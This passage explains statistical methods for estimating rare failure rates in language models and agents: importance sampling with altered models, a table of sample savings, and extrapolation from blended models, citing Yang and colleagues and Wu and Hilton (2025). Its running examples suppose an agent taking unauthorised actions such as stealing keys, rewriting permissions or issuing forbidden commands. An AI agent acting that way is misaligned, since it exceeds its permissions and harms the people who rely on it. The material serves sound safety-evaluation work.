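Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, with better reference values. They estimated the probabilities of 319 events in outputs of 10 to 50 tokens from two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2. In most cases, the event was that a particular token appeared. For 50-token outputs and probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to be correct within a factor of ten, while a direct average needed about 92 million. Even counting the preparation of the altered model, the method used roughly 1/950 as much computing as the direct average.

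The savings were much smaller for events that required several tokens. The table gives results for three words appearing within ten tokens of GPT-2's output, at the same accuracy.

| Event | Probability | Samples, direct average | Samples, importance sampling | Total computing saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words in a set order | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | None: 2.4 times the cost |
| Three words in a set order | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35-fold |
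| Three words in any order | 1 in 12,400 | 37,162 | 640 | None: 1.8 times the cost |
| Three words in any order | 1 in 269,000 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11-fold |

At a probability near one in 10,000, like coding's failure rate in the running example, preparing the altered model took more compute than it saved. This could differ for agents, because a complete run with tools takes far more compute than generating ten tokens. But an unauthorised action can take many more forms than the harder case in the table, three words in any order. Yang and colleagues say that testing on realistic failures remains difficult because nobody knows their true probabilities.

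They computed their reference values with a simpler technique that evaluators could borrow. For each output, they added up the probability that the model gave the target token at each position until it first appeared, rather than checking whether it appeared. Every output then contributes a small positive number, even if the token never appears. For the rarest events in 50-token outputs, the relative error was 0.74%. An evaluator could similarly record how likely an agent was to issue a forbidden command each time it refused, if the command can be written in only one or two ways.

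### Extrapolating from altered models

An analyst can also avoid weights by extrapolating. One way is to blend the original and altered models in several proportions, measure the failure rate where it is high enough to do so easily, and extend the trend to the original. Suppose blends with 60%, 40% and 20% of the altered model fail in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of runs. These points lie on a straight line when the failure rate is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and extending the line gives an estimate of 0.01% for the original model.

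The line may not stay straight, and small measurement errors grow as it extends. If the last measurement were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the fitted line would end at 0.025%. Unlike importance sampling, extrapolation stays wrong on average if the assumed trend is wrong, however many runs are added.

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with a different kind of extrapolation, which fits a distribution to a model's internal values and extends it into the tail. They used very small models and estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times. Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both approaches beat direct sampling. They remain interested in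 extrapolation because importance sampling has to find actual examples of the rare output, which may sometimes be too hard.

Like importance sampling, blending can miss a type of failure if the altered model is badly chosen. If the altered agent steals keys more often than the original but rewrites permissions no more often, the measured trend will come almost entirely from stolen keys. The fitted line may then leave out half of the original agent's failures, even if it fits the data perfectly.
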